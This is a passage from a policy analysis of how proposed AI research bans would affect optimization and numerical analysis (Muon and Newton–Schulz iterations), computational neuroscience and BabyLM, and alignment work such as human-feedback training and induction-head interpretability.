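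AI also differs in the size of its private sector. Private companies do most frontier AI research, whereas Furman and colleagues estimate that private funding for human embryonic stem cell research roughly matched public funding after 2001. A limit on federal grants would therefore leave much more of AI research untouched. If a ban covered everyone, large companies could hire lawyers and move staff to permitted projects. University groups and small firms would find this harder, and Gross's results suggest that they would be the most likely to leave the field.

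## Effects on statistics, optimization and operations research

Mathematical fields are probably the most exposed to a ban on publishing algorithmic research. Training a neural network is an optimization problem, and developers solve it with methods from statistics and numerical analysis, the study of how to calculate quickly and accurately on a computer. Operations research uses many of the same methods to plan schedules, routes and supplies, so one paper can help a hospital, an airline and an AI company.

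### Where training methods come from

In 1951, the statisticians Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro published a way to approach a target when every measurement is noisy. Suppose a pharmacologist wants to find the dose to which half of patients respond. She tries a dose, observes the result, and corrects the next dose by a step that shrinks over time:

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ − aₙyₙ

Here xₙ is the current dose, yₙ is the observed error and aₙ is the step size. Developers train networks with nearly the same rule, stochastic gradient descent. In that rule, x is the full set of weights and y is the gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would change the loss. The computer estimates the gradient from a random batch of text, so the estimate is noisy too. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) cites the 1951 paper among the origins of the optimizers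 it compares.

Most of the arithmetic in training is matrix multiplication. Its speed depends on numerical linear algebra, which deals with calculations on large matrices, and on low-precision arithmetic, in which the chip rounds each number to 16 bits or fewer.

### How the Muon optimizer works

For about a decade, most developers trained language models with an optimizer called Adam or its variant AdamW. AdamW adjusts each weight separately, using running averages of that weight's gradient and of the gradient's square. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues published in 2024, treats the weights in a layer as one matrix W. At each step it averages the new gradient G into a running total M, and then updates the weights:

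Mₜ = βMₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)Gₜ

Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ − λ polar(Mₜ)

The number β sets how long old gradients count, and λ sets the step size. The polar function is the unusual part. A matrix stretches some directions more than others, and its singular values are the amounts of stretch. Any matrix can be written as M = UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values and U and V hold the directions. The polar function replaces M with UVᵀ, which sets every singular value to 1. If a few directions dominate M, an ordinary update mostly moves the weights in those directions, while Muon moves the weights equally far in every direction.

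Calculating U and V exactly would take too long on AI chips. Muon approximates the answer with a Newton–Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplication. It first divides M by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so that no singular value is above 1. In its classical form, it then repeats

X ← 1.5X − 0.5XXᵀX.

Each repetition turns every singular value x into 1.5x − 0.5x³ and leaves the directions unchanged. Values near 1 reach 1 quickly, but small ones grow by only half at each step. Jordan therefore used a longer formula, 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵, which he found by numerical search. The table shows two singular values over five steps, the number Muon normally uses.

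| Step | Classical, from 0.8 | Classical, from 0.01 | Jordan's, from 0.8 | Jordan's, from 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.015 | 0.98 | 0.034 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.022 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.034 | 1.09 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.051 | 0.70 | 1.09 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.076 | 1.12 | 0.70 |

Jordan's formula never settles at 1, but it brings small values close to 1 much sooner, and training tolerates the remaining error.

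### What numerical analysts added

In *The Polar Express* (2025), Amsel, Persson and colleagues at New York University and the Flatiron Institute improved the iteration by using a different formula at each step. They start with the range that could contain the singular values, choose the formula that brings the whole range as close to 1 as possible, calculate the new range, and repeat. They proved that no other sequence of formulas of the same kind has a smaller worst-case error. When they trained a GPT-2 model with 774 million weights on a billion tokens (pieces of text), the loss fell to 3.340 with their formulas, compared with 3.398 with Jordan's.

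Other groups have worked on the same few lines of algebra. *Turbo-Muon* (2025) prepares the matrix so that one of the five steps is unnecessary, and *PRISM* (2026) speeds up a wider family of calculations that includes matrix square roots. *Gram Newton-Schulz* (Zhang, Amsel and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation in each step. Most weight matrices in a language model are rectangular. If a matrix X has four times as many columns as rows, XXᵀ has a quarter as many entries as X, so the method runs most of the iteration on XXᵀ and multiplies by X at the end. The result is the same apart from rounding errors.

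The first version failed in training because rounding errors grew until the numbers overflowed. Recalculating XXᵀ partway through fixed this. The final version cuts the time for the Newton–Schulz calculation by 40–50%. That calculation takes 2–17% of total training time, so the overall saving is roughly 1–8.5%.

### How large Muon's advantage is

Early reports suggested that the Muon optimizer halves the compute needed to train a model. *Muon* (2025) found that it reached any given loss with 48–52% of the operations AdamW used, and *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) describes an earlier result of up to 2x compute efficiency.

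Wen and colleagues suspected that many such comparisons used a poorly tuned AdamW. They found that changing only the learning rate in a popular recipe for small models could make AdamW up to twice as fast. After tuning every optimizer separately, they measured how much training text each needed to reach the same loss. AdamW needed 1.4 times as much text as the best matrix-based optimizers, a group that includes Muon, in models with 0.1 billion weights, but only 1.1 times as much in models with 1.2 billion.

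Later work is somewhat more favorable to Muon. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) again found a gain of about 10% for ordinary Muon at 1.2 billion weights. A modified version gained 20–30%, and its advantage grew with longer training. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) tested models with 30 and 72 billion weights. In the larger model, Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW while processing twice as much text per update. Processing more text per update lets developers use more chips at once, a benefit that comparing total operations can miss.

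Using less data or fewer operations doesn't always save time. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) trained four small models on a single chip. With equal data, the optimizer Muon had a lower loss than AdamW in all 20 paired tests. But Muon's standard code processed data at less than half AdamW's speed, so with equal time AdamW did better on both language models. Akhtar and colleagues warn against applying this result to larger models or faster code, and Zhang and colleagues' method is an example of faster code.

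Researchers also disagree about whether the advantage lasts. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, found that models pretrained with AdamW performed better after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) once the pretraining data was large enough. In *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026), however, 1.2-billion-weight models pretrained on eight times the usual amount of data for their size did better on all four benchmarks when developers used Muon throughout. The reversal may need still more data or depend on the task.

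Developers seem convinced that Muon's gain is real. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists three leading Chinese models, Kimi K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4, among those trained with Muon. *On MUON optimization* (2026) notes that Muon and its variants are overrepresented among the most capable models whose optimizer is public. The careful comparisons at around a billion weights point to a gain of 1.1x to 1.3x rather than 2x. At the usual estimate of 3x a year for algorithmic progress, a 1.1x gain equals one month of progress, 1.3x about three months, and 2x nearly eight.

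### Whether the drafts would restrict the iteration papers

Amsel and colleagues' paper would almost certainly fall under the draft in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which covers even small improvements to optimizers. Zhang and colleagues' method would also fall under it, because it makes training more efficient even though it doesn't improve the model.

Article VIII of the MIRI agreement would probably allow both papers. One reports a saving of at most 8.5%, which is not dramatic. Amsel and colleagues report a lower loss but no equivalent saving in compute, so an official would have to estimate whether the gain was significant. The wider ban that Scher and colleagues call for in their commentary would cover both papers.

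If officials classified such work as banned rather than controlled, the rule against teaching would also matter. Rakhuba presented the optimizer in an October 2025 lecture on numerical linear algebra at HSE University in Russia (*Matrix Optimization and Muon*, 2025). Neither draft makes clear whether a lecturer could still explain an existing optimizer after officials banned research to improve it.

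A limit on the size of experiments would not have stopped this work. Using the standard estimate of six operations per weight per token, the largest runs in Wen and colleagues' comparison took about 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP, below the level at which the MIRI agreement requires approval. The tests on models with 30 and 72 billion weights took roughly 5 × 10^22 FLOP each, counting only the weights used for each token. Researchers would need approval to show that an optimizer worked at that scale, but could still invent one without it.

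### The same iteration in chemistry

Quantum chemists used Newton–Schulz iterations before Muon existed. Their calculations of how electrons behave in a molecule or solid involve functions of very large matrices. *CP2K* (2020) describes a chemistry program that uses the iteration by default to find the inverses and square roots of such matrices.

Amsel and colleagues drew on a 2014 method by Chen and Chow that also changed the formula at each step. According to *Reducing Numerical Precision Requirements in Quantum Chemistry Calculations* (2024), Chow's group also used a related iteration to make a chemistry program run better on the Tianhe-2 supercomputer. In 2014, a reviewer looking for dangerous AI research would have had no reason to stop Chen and Chow's paper, because the optimizer it later helped did not exist for another ten years.

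Restricting only the fast, rough versions of these algorithms could still affect chemistry. A supporter of restrictions might propose this because AI and science have traditionally needed different versions. Scientists often want sixteen correct digits, which Amsel and colleagues call overkill for deep learning. But chemists increasingly want fast, rough methods too. *Towards Electronic Structure-Based Ab-Initio Molecular Dynamics Simulations* (2021) ran Newton–Schulz in 16-bit arithmetic on AI chips, for simulations meant to reach hundreds of millions of atoms. *A Submatrix-Based Method for Approximate Matrix Function Evaluation* (2020) found that energies from a similar low-precision calculation stayed within 5 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom of the accurate result. *Efficient Mixed-Precision Matrix Factorization of the Inverse Overlap Matrix* (2024) adapts another chemistry calculation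 to AI chips, which handle the traditional approach poorly.

Chemists also borrow from AI. The software package nequip, which trains networks to simulate atoms, includes a version of Muon copied largely from Jordan's code. The exemption for applications would protect a chemist who uses Muon this way, but she would not get the improvements that general AI researchers were no longer allowed to make. She would also miss future speedups from better AI chips, because both drafts restrict research on chip design.

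### Other methods that cross over

Variance reduction makes a noisy estimate more precise without collecting much more data. An operations researcher who simulates waiting times at a hospital can correct each result by comparing it with a simpler queue whose average wait she knows exactly. The same idea makes gradients less noisy when training a machine learning model. Mars, an optimizer based on it, was introduced with a claimed speedup of 2x, but Wen and colleagues measured less than 1.2x on average for the group of optimizers that includes it. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) ranked Mars above Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute the difference largely to that study's smaller batches, whose gradients have more noise to remove.

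Randomized matrix methods multiply a huge matrix by a small random one to produce a summary that takes much less computation to analyze. Geneticists use them to find the main patterns of variation among hundreds of thousands of people. Zhang and colleagues think the technique doesn't apply to Muon's main calculation, but the optimizer Dion uses a related approximation to reduce the data that chips must exchange. A large enough reduction would help decentralized training, which both drafts specifically mention.

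Approximate Bayesian inference estimates which values of an unknown quantity fit the evidence when an exact calculation would take too long. The statistician Håvard Rue helped develop a version that epidemiologists use to map disease. He and Emtiyaz Khan later showed that several optimizers for neural networks follow from one Bayesian rule. A better approximation could therefore suggest a better optimizer, or show which weights a developer can remove.

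Some statisticians study why models with more parameters than data points can still predict well. This matters in medicine, where a study may measure 20,000 genes in 200 patients. In AI, a theory of very wide networks helps developers choose settings on a small model and transfer them to a large one, which saves expensive trial runs. Wen and colleagues call this line of work pivotal, and they found that one badly chosen setting can double the cost of training.

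Linear programming finds the cheapest plan that satisfies a set of limits, such as which power stations should run tomorrow. Traditional solvers rely on steps that are hard to divide among thousands of small processors. First-order solvers use simpler steps, mostly multiplying a matrix by a vector, so they run well on graphics chips. They could help AI developers divide work among chips, or assign pieces of text to the specialized parts of a large model. These solvers are less closely connected to better training than an optimizer is, though the book's draft covers ways of dividing work among chips.

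Delivery companies need short routes through many addresses, and researchers have trained neural networks to propose them. In 2019, Wouter Kool and colleagues had a network produce several routes for each problem and compared each route with the average of the others, which made the learning signal less noisy. Developers later used the same method to compare answers when training language models from human feedback. An official enforcing the prohibition would probably have allowed the 2019 paper because it presented a method for planning routes.

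Under the MIRI agreement, most papers on these topics would be allowed, because their effect on general AI is small or unknown. The book's draft would restrict any paper that improved frontier training, regardless of the author's intent.

### How much the fields overlap

Individual careers show the overlap. Noah Amsel worked with numerical analysts on the improved formulas and then with Tri Dao, who co-invented FlashAttention, on the faster version. Rakhuba, who gave the lecture on Muon, has also published a faster Newton–Schulz iteration with two colleagues. The documentation for Optax, an open library of training methods, cites both his paper and the one by Amsel and colleagues. The Amsel paper appeared at ICLR, a machine learning conference, although much of it is approximation theory. Two of its authors work at the Flatiron Institute, which belongs to the Simons Foundation, a funder of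 mathematics and physics as well.

These examples come from a topic with unusually strong overlap, so they can't show how common overlap is. Scher and colleagues estimate that about a million people work at the main AI hardware companies, and that several million or tens of millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. They give no figure for statisticians, numerical analysts or operations researchers. Neither draft estimates how many authors, journals and funders these fields share with AI, or how often the fields cite each other. Without such figures, it is impossible to say whether a ban would affect 1% of optimization papers or 30%.

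### Whether the application exemption is enough

Most work in these fields has nothing to do with general AI. A biostatistician who compares two cancer drugs, or an engineer who schedules trains, is working on a specific application, which the MIRI agreement exempts. This is the best reply to the broadest fear about the agreement, that a ban on AI algorithms would shut down applied statistics. The reply is weaker as a defense of the book's draft, because its Article VIII has no such exemption.

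General-purpose mathematics is harder to protect this way. A numerical analyst who proves a theorem about polar decompositions has no particular application, so she can't rely on an exemption for research "focused on specific applications". Her paper is legal only if its effect on AI is small, and that effect can grow after publication, as it did with Chen and Chow's work.

Officials could exempt any paper that doesn't mention AI training. This would protect most pure mathematicians, but it would be easy to evade. Amsel and colleagues could have left out their GPT-2 experiments and published only the theorem and the formulas. A developer could still have put the formulas into Muon, since they replace a few lines of existing code. The book's draft avoids this loophole because its test is what a method would improve, but that test could also restrict mathematicians who have never trained a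 network.

The conflict would be greatest for a large advance. Suppose a mathematician found a practical way to multiply big matrices with half the usual operations. Weather forecasters, engineers and chemists would benefit, but so would anyone training a general AI model. Governments could preserve the benefit to science by letting her publish and halving the compute cap, but people with hidden or unmonitored chips would keep the gain.

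## Effects on computational neuroscience and cognitive science

The human brain learns language, vision and movement on about as much power as a dim light bulb. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Bridging Brains and AI* describes a workshop whose participants called understanding how brains are so efficient an important research goal. Anyone who wanted to build general AI on a few chips would also want to understand this.

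In their commentary on Article VIII, Scher and colleagues say they would consider restricting connectomics (brain mapping) and brain-inspired AI later, "if research in those paradigms seems likely to lead to ASI". They also note that people learn from less data than AI systems do, which they cite as evidence that better algorithms exist.

### The gap between children and language models

Warstadt, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* that a child encounters fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), roughly 100,000 times as much. The start-up Flapping Airplanes, which wants to close this gap, estimates it at a factor of 100,000 to a million, according to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*.

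Training methods that need less data can also need less compute, because training compute grows in proportion to the amount of text. If a method reached the same result with a thousandth of the text and a model of the same size, a training run of 10^25 FLOP would shrink to 10^22, which 16 H100s could complete in about a week. A psychologist who discovers how infants learn from so little data might therefore contribute to such a method without intending to build AI.

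The gap between the number of words a child hears and the number a language model trains on is weaker evidence for a better algorithm than it looks. A child also learns by seeing, touching and acting, which a word count leaves out, and evolution shaped the brain before the child heard anything. Some methods that reduce the data needed also don't reduce compute. If a developer trains a model on the same text a hundred times, the model needs less text but just as much computation.

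### Dopamine and prediction errors

Ideas have moved between AI and brain research for decades. In the 1980s, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto drew on psychologists' theories of animal learning to develop temporal-difference learning, which trains a program to predict future reward. At each step the program calculates an error:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward the program has just received, V is the reward it predicts from a given situation, and γ sets how much less later rewards count. The program then adjusts its prediction in proportion to δ.

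Wolfram Schultz had been recording dopamine-releasing neurons in monkeys that received juice after a signal. Suppose the juice is worth 1 and the discount factor γ is 1. Before the monkey learns what the signal means, it expects nothing, so the juice produces a prediction error of 1. Once it has learned, the signal raises its expectation from 0 to 1, so the error of 1 occurs at the signal instead. The juice now produces no error (1 + 0 − 1 = 0), and if it fails to arrive, the error is −1. The neurons' firing followed the same pattern, dropping below its normal rate when the juice was missing. Schultz, Dayan and Montague described this match in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997).

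A later refinement came from AI research. In 2017, DeepMind researchers found that game-playing programs did better if they predicted a range of possible rewards instead of an average. In 2020, DeepMind and Harvard researchers reported signs of the same scheme in mice, whose dopamine neurons varied in how large a reward they predicted. *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain* (Masset et al., 2025) found that individual neurons in mice also discount delayed rewards at different rates, as if each had its own γ.

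Dopamine matters in addiction and Parkinson's disease, so this work is relevant to medicine. If a research ban had been in force in 2017, officials would have had to decide whether the game-playing method might improve general AI. If they had stopped it, the neuroscientists might not have known what to look for in mice.

### Networks as models of vision

Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, looked for networks that were good at recognizing objects and compared them with neural recordings from monkeys that had viewed thousands of images. Their best network predicted about half of the explainable variation in a high-level visual area, though they had not used the recordings to build it. Networks that recognized objects better also tended to predict neural responses better.

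This suggested that vision scientists would benefit from each improvement in AI, but the benefit may be shrinking. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (Gokce and Schrimpf, 2025) compared more than 600 networks. As the networks grew, their behavior kept becoming more like people's, but their match with neural recordings leveled off. A halt to larger and better vision models might therefore harm this field less than it would have in 2014, though the field would still need new kinds of networks to test as theories.

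### Wiring diagrams

A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but leaves out much of how they respond. Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) inferred some of this for the fruit fly. They built a network from the known wiring of 64 cell types in the fly's visual system, then used ordinary AI training to find the remaining 734 parameters by having the network estimate motion in video. The network's predictions agreed with measurements of neural activity from 26 studies.

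Researchers now have a map of the wiring of the whole adult fly brain. *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026) connected this wiring to a model of the fly's eye and trained the resulting network to recognize colors and shapes and to distinguish quantities. It then compared the network with others that had the same numbers of neurons and synapses but randomized connections. The real wiring did best among those that were similarly economical. *Connectome-Based Modelling Reveals Orientation Maps in the Drosophila Optic Lobe* (Liew, Lin and colleagues, 2026) simulated the fly's brain with spiking neurons and found orderly maps of edge orientation, which scientists had long associated with the layered cortex of mammals.

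It's hard to know how much of such results is due to the wiring. *FlyHack* (2026) compares the model by Lappalainen and colleagues with other families of networks and warns that the families also differ in their training and in how they handle time.

The MICrONS project, which published its main results in 2025, recorded more than 70,000 neurons in about a cubic millimeter of a mouse's visual cortex while the mouse watched videos. Its researchers then sliced the tissue and traced more than 500 million synapses. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* (Ding et al., 2025) trained an artificial neural network on the recordings to estimate what each neuron responds to, and found that neurons that preferred similar features were more likely to connect. A simple artificial network developed a similar pattern when trained on a classification task.

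A map of the brain's wiring does not directly reveal how the brain learns. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), Steven Byrnes compares a map of the cortex to the weights of a trained model, which give only indirect information about the algorithm that produced them. Byrnes works on the safety of brain-like AI and wants the cortex's learning algorithm to be discovered as late as possible. He still favors faster brain mapping because he expects it to help mostly with understanding the deep structures that produce drives and social instincts. Marblestone and Payne, in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, similarly complain that existing maps of the cortex omit the circuits most relevant to reward and self-control. Connectomics is therefore a strange field for the commentary to single out, since Byrnes shares the drafters' fear and would rather speed it up.

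### Learning rules that a brain could use

Developers train neural networks by backpropagation, which sends the error backward through the same weights that carried the signal forward. Real synapses mostly carry signals one way, so neuroscientists look for learning rules that don't need the same weights in both directions. In *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, Lillicrap and colleagues (2016) sent the error back through fixed random weights instead. Their network misclassified 2.1% of handwritten digits, compared with 2.4% for ordinary backpropagation.

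The rule did much worse on a harder task. Bartunov and colleagues (2018) tested it and several related rules on sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. It misclassified about 93% of the photographs, compared with about 71% for backpropagation in the same kind of network.

Researchers have since made other brain-inspired rules work in deeper networks. Innocenti and colleagues (2025) used predictive coding, in which each layer predicts the activity of the next, to train networks of up to 128 layers on simple classification tasks. They succeeded partly by borrowing the theory that AI developers use to transfer settings from small models to large ones.

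Frontier developers have little reason to adopt a learning rule that only approaches backpropagation's performance. But a rule that let each part of a network learn from nearby signals could help decentralized training, which both drafts restrict, because chips in different cities would need to exchange less data. An inspector might therefore object to such a rule, even if a neuroscientist proposed it to explain how brains learn without a central controller.

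### Training a model on a child's share of words

BabyLM, a yearly competition that began in 2023, relates most directly to the drafters' point about data. Entrants train language models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller division. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) invite papers on both training efficiency and cognitive modeling, and add a division for English, Dutch and Chinese. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) reports on a separate competition for data-efficient language models in Chinese.

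*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes 32 models. Its table gives scores for language tasks, where higher is better.

| Model | Division | Language score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, an older design | 100 million words | 55.4 |
| Best model based on the previous year's winner | 100 million words | 63.0 |
| Best new entry | 100 million words | 58.4 |
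| Best model based on the previous year's winner | 10 million words | 57.3 |
| Best new entry | 10 million words | 58.3 |

Some models did about as well on a grammar test as a Llama model with 70 billion weights, but all scored below people on tests of understanding. Many entrants tried to put the training text in a helpful order, but the most effective changes were to the network's design and the training objective. The treaty drafters are worried about these kinds of improvement.

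The experiments use very little compute. Charpentier and colleagues' larger standard model had about 120 million weights and processed 1.6 billion tokens, counting repetitions. Training it took about 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP, which one H100 can perform in less than an hour. No compute cap in either draft would affect it.

The models are also evidence in an old dispute about how much grammar children could learn from hearing speech. In *BabyLM's First Constructions* (2025), models trained on realistic amounts of text learned various grammatical constructions, which supports the view that a learner can pick up much of grammar from patterns in what it hears. The paper cautions against hasty conclusions about people, since the models learn differently. Wilcox et al. (2025) agree that a child-sized dataset can be enough for a model to generalize well, but add that no one has yet achieved this with mechanisms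 a child might plausibly use.

Making training more like childhood hasn't reliably helped. In *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025), models trained with reinforcement learning inspired by child development scored below the baseline on most tasks.

The same competition also serves researchers who do not study children. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) used it to test a design for learning from limited data. Other researchers use it to compare models with people. According to *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026), the 2026 tests check whether the same words are difficult for a model and for human readers, and whether the model learns words in the same order as children. An official could not tell the two groups apart by their methods, because a change to the training objective might serve either purpose.

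The official could not rely on the scores either. *Mask and You Shall Receive* (Edman and Fraser, 2025) describes the entry that won the award for language tasks in the 10-million-word division. Edman and Fraser doubted the competition's overall measure because one of their models scored higher than any other they had introduced, despite an error in its training. A method that gains a point with 10 million words may also not help a developer who trains on trillions, and only a large experiment would show whether it does.

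### How the drafts would treat each kind of work

Much of neuroscience uses neural networks only as tools. Jain and Lichtman (2026) expect AI to help trace the brain's wiring and find wiring patterns that mark neurological and psychiatric diseases. *A Face ID pioneer's NeuroAI startup raises $52M* (Dina, 2026) reports that the start-up Hemispheric has built a model with 6 billion weights that reads brain signals from outside the skull. The MIRI agreement's exemption for applications explicitly includes medical diagnosis and "scientific discovery". The draft in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lacks that exemption, but using an existing network is not research into better AI. A laboratory that improved the network's training might still violate that draft.

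Other researchers treat a network as a theory of the brain, as in the studies of dopamine, vision and the fly. The MIRI agreement would probably allow this work at first, since the networks are small and specialized. The book's draft is harder to apply because it restricts research into "computer artificial intelligence paradigms beyond machine learning". Lappalainen and colleagues trained their fly model by machine learning, so that clause would not cover it. Liew and colleagues simulated neurons from the measured wiring, which an official could call a different paradigm. The simulation could therefore face more restriction than the trained model, although it is no closer to general AI.

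A third group tries to derive new learning algorithms from the brain. The MIRI agreement would restrict their work if it produced a significant or dramatic gain for general AI, and could restrict the whole approach if it began to look like a route to ASI. The book's draft would restrict the approach if officials considered it a new paradigm, whether or not it worked well. Both drafts also restrict more efficient AI chips, which could include neuromorphic chips that imitate neurons. Researchers already use the fly's wiring diagram in work on these chips.

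| Work | MIRI agreement | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing neurons or reading brain signals with AI | Allowed | Use allowed, better training methods possibly restricted |
| Mapping a brain's wiring | Allowed now, could be restricted later | Probably allowed, since a map is not an AI system |
| Networks as theories of the brain | Probably allowed | Mostly allowed, simulations unclear |
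| BabyLM methods | Probably allowed while gains are small | Restricted if they would improve frontier models |
| New learning algorithms from the brain | Restricted if the gain is large or the approach looks likely to lead to ASI | Probably restricted |

### Whether the brain could supply a cheap route to ASI

The drafters' worry about new paradigms would be most serious if the brain's algorithm could run on ordinary hardware. In *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes argues that 10^14 operations per second would be more than enough to run human-level AI, about what one gaming graphics card can do. Twenty years at that rate is 6.3 × 10^22 operations. If a program could learn as a person does from birth, twenty years of learning would fit under the MIRI agreement's cap of 10^24 FLOP and take about a month and a half on 16 H100s.

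A commenter objected that Byrnes overlooks how differently graphics chips and brains compute. Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety research, says of such estimates more generally that having hardware fast enough to run an AI system doesn't provide the software or the computing power to train it. The figure for an upbringing also assumes that someone already knows the design a newborn starts with, and finding that design might take many failed attempts.

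Investors are funding attempts to make AI more efficient by studying the brain. Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish* (2026) reports that Flourish, a start-up that studies real neurons, has raised $500 million and promises AI that needs only as much power as a laptop. A search on this scale could find something that a few academic laboratories would miss, though the funding doesn't show that the approach will work.

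*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* describes how the danger might arise from attempts to copy a human mind into a computer. Long before researchers could copy a whole person, they would understand parts of the brain well enough for AI companies to use that knowledge. Researchers might also fill gaps in their knowledge with machine learning, as Lappalainen and colleagues did for the fly, and so produce something more capable but less human. According to the essay, however, normal neuroscience is unlikely to produce dangerous copies of the brain's algorithms any time soon. Its argument supports limits on a few ambitious projects but gives little reason to restrict the rest of the field.

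The harm from a wide restriction is easier to predict than the benefit. Scientists would lose tools and theories they already use to study perception, language and disease, and some would avoid lawful topics out of caution. The benefit would be a lower chance of a discovery whose probability nobody has estimated well. The harm seems to outweigh the benefit for brain mapping and for neural networks used as theories. The balance is closer for brain-inspired algorithms, because a single success could make the limits on chips ineffective and researchers often run their experiments on hardware that no inspector would monitor.

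The MIRI agreement would wait until a paradigm looks dangerous before restricting it, which would spare most of this work for now but make long projects riskier to fund. In a 2023 comment on Byrnes's article, a software engineer from a Princeton connectomics laboratory guessed that mapping a whole mouse brain might take about a decade, and called that somewhat optimistic. A funder would have to commit money for that long, knowing that officials could restrict the field before the map was finished.

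## Costs to alignment and interpretability research

Scher and colleagues want a halt because nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, meaning how to make it pursue the goals people intend. They suggest lifting the restrictions only under conditions such as the alignment field having "a years-long track record" of solving problems and wide agreement that its methods would work on a superintelligence. If the research ban slowed alignment work, the halt would have to last longer. But some alignment work has also made AI more capable, so a ban that ignored it would miss some research that advances capabilities.

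### What the drafts allow

Article VIII of the MIRI agreement does not mention alignment or interpretability, the study of what a model computes internally. The exemption for specific applications would not cover research on why chatbots deceive their users.

Much of her work would stay legal because it doesn't make AI more capable. She could also run large existing models without approval. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that would go unmonitored, have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the 671 billion weights of DeepSeek-V3 at one byte each. But before she could test a new safety method in a run above 10^22 FLOP, officials would have to add the method to their list of approved techniques.

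Article IV allows exceptions for safety evaluations. Officials could approve a supervised training run above the cap of 10^24 FLOP, perhaps to test whether a suspected danger appears in a larger model. Smaller evaluation runs could get a presumption of approval. The draft in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a similar exception. Both exceptions cover training runs but not restricted research.

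The MIRI agreement's technical body could also test new models under Article XIII, and could publish detailed results if its director thought this might reduce the risk of human extinction. Countries would need the owner's consent to examine models they had not trained, and the article gives independent researchers no access of their own.

Testing can be dual-use. To find the worst a model could do, an evaluator has to find prompts that bring out its full ability, and a user can copy those prompts to get better work from the same model. Scher and colleagues want officials to watch for such discoveries. In their commentary, they propose extending the research ban to advances in inference, which could include the evaluator's methods.

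### Learning from human feedback

The best-known alignment method with commercial value is learning from human feedback. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to train AI on goals that people can recognize but can't easily write down. They showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which looked more like a backflip. A second network, the reward model, learned to give each clip a score r that predicted these choices:

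P(a person prefers clip 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

If the first clip scores 2 points higher, the model predicts that people will choose it 88% of the time. The researchers then trained the robot to earn high scores, which took far less human effort than having people judge every attempt.

OpenAI later applied the method to GPT-3. In 2022 it reported that people preferred answers from a model with 1.3 billion weights trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT, released that November, used nearly the same method. Developers have since adapted this kind of reinforcement learning to train reasoning models.

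A compute cap would not have prevented any of this. Reinforcement learning on the largest version of GPT-3 took about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, less than 2% of the compute used for the original training and half the level at which the MIRI agreement requires approval. Only the research ban could have stopped it, and a reviewer in 2017 would have had to judge the work from a paper about simulated robots and video games.

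Christiano argued in 2023 that the research had probably done little to speed up AI. He thought companies would soon have found another way to make their models useful, and that holding the method back would have led to a more sudden jump later. Critics replied that ChatGPT's success drew a lot of money and talent into AI. The size of the effect remains a matter of judgment, because nobody can observe what would have happened if Christiano's group had not published.

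### From understanding a model to designing one

Interpretability can also help capability research in less direct ways. In 2022, Anthropic researchers described induction heads, parts of a transformer that continue a repeated pattern. If a text contains "Mrs. Alvarez" and later "Mrs.", an induction head uses the earlier occurrence to raise the probability that "Alvarez" comes next. The researchers argued that induction heads explain much of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt.

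Later that year, a Stanford group that included Tri Dao used the finding to test possible replacements for attention that needed less compute. The existing candidates did badly on small artificial tasks that required this kind of recall, so the group designed a new layer, H3, to do well on them. A small model that combined H3 with two attention layers predicted text better than a comparable transformer. H3's successor, Hyena, matched transformers with 20% less training compute on passages of about 2,000 tokens. Dao and Albert Gu tested their Mamba design on an induction task in 2023, and Nvidia and other companies have since released models that mix Mamba layers with attention.

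The interpretability work gave these designers a quick way to diagnose a weakness. They might have found the weakness anyway, since researchers had used similar recall tests for years. Neither draft would clearly have restricted the paper on induction heads, because it described existing models and proposed no improvement. The book's draft would have restricted H3 and Hyena. If it worked, a ban of that kind could spare most interpretability research and still stop developers from acting on the findings.

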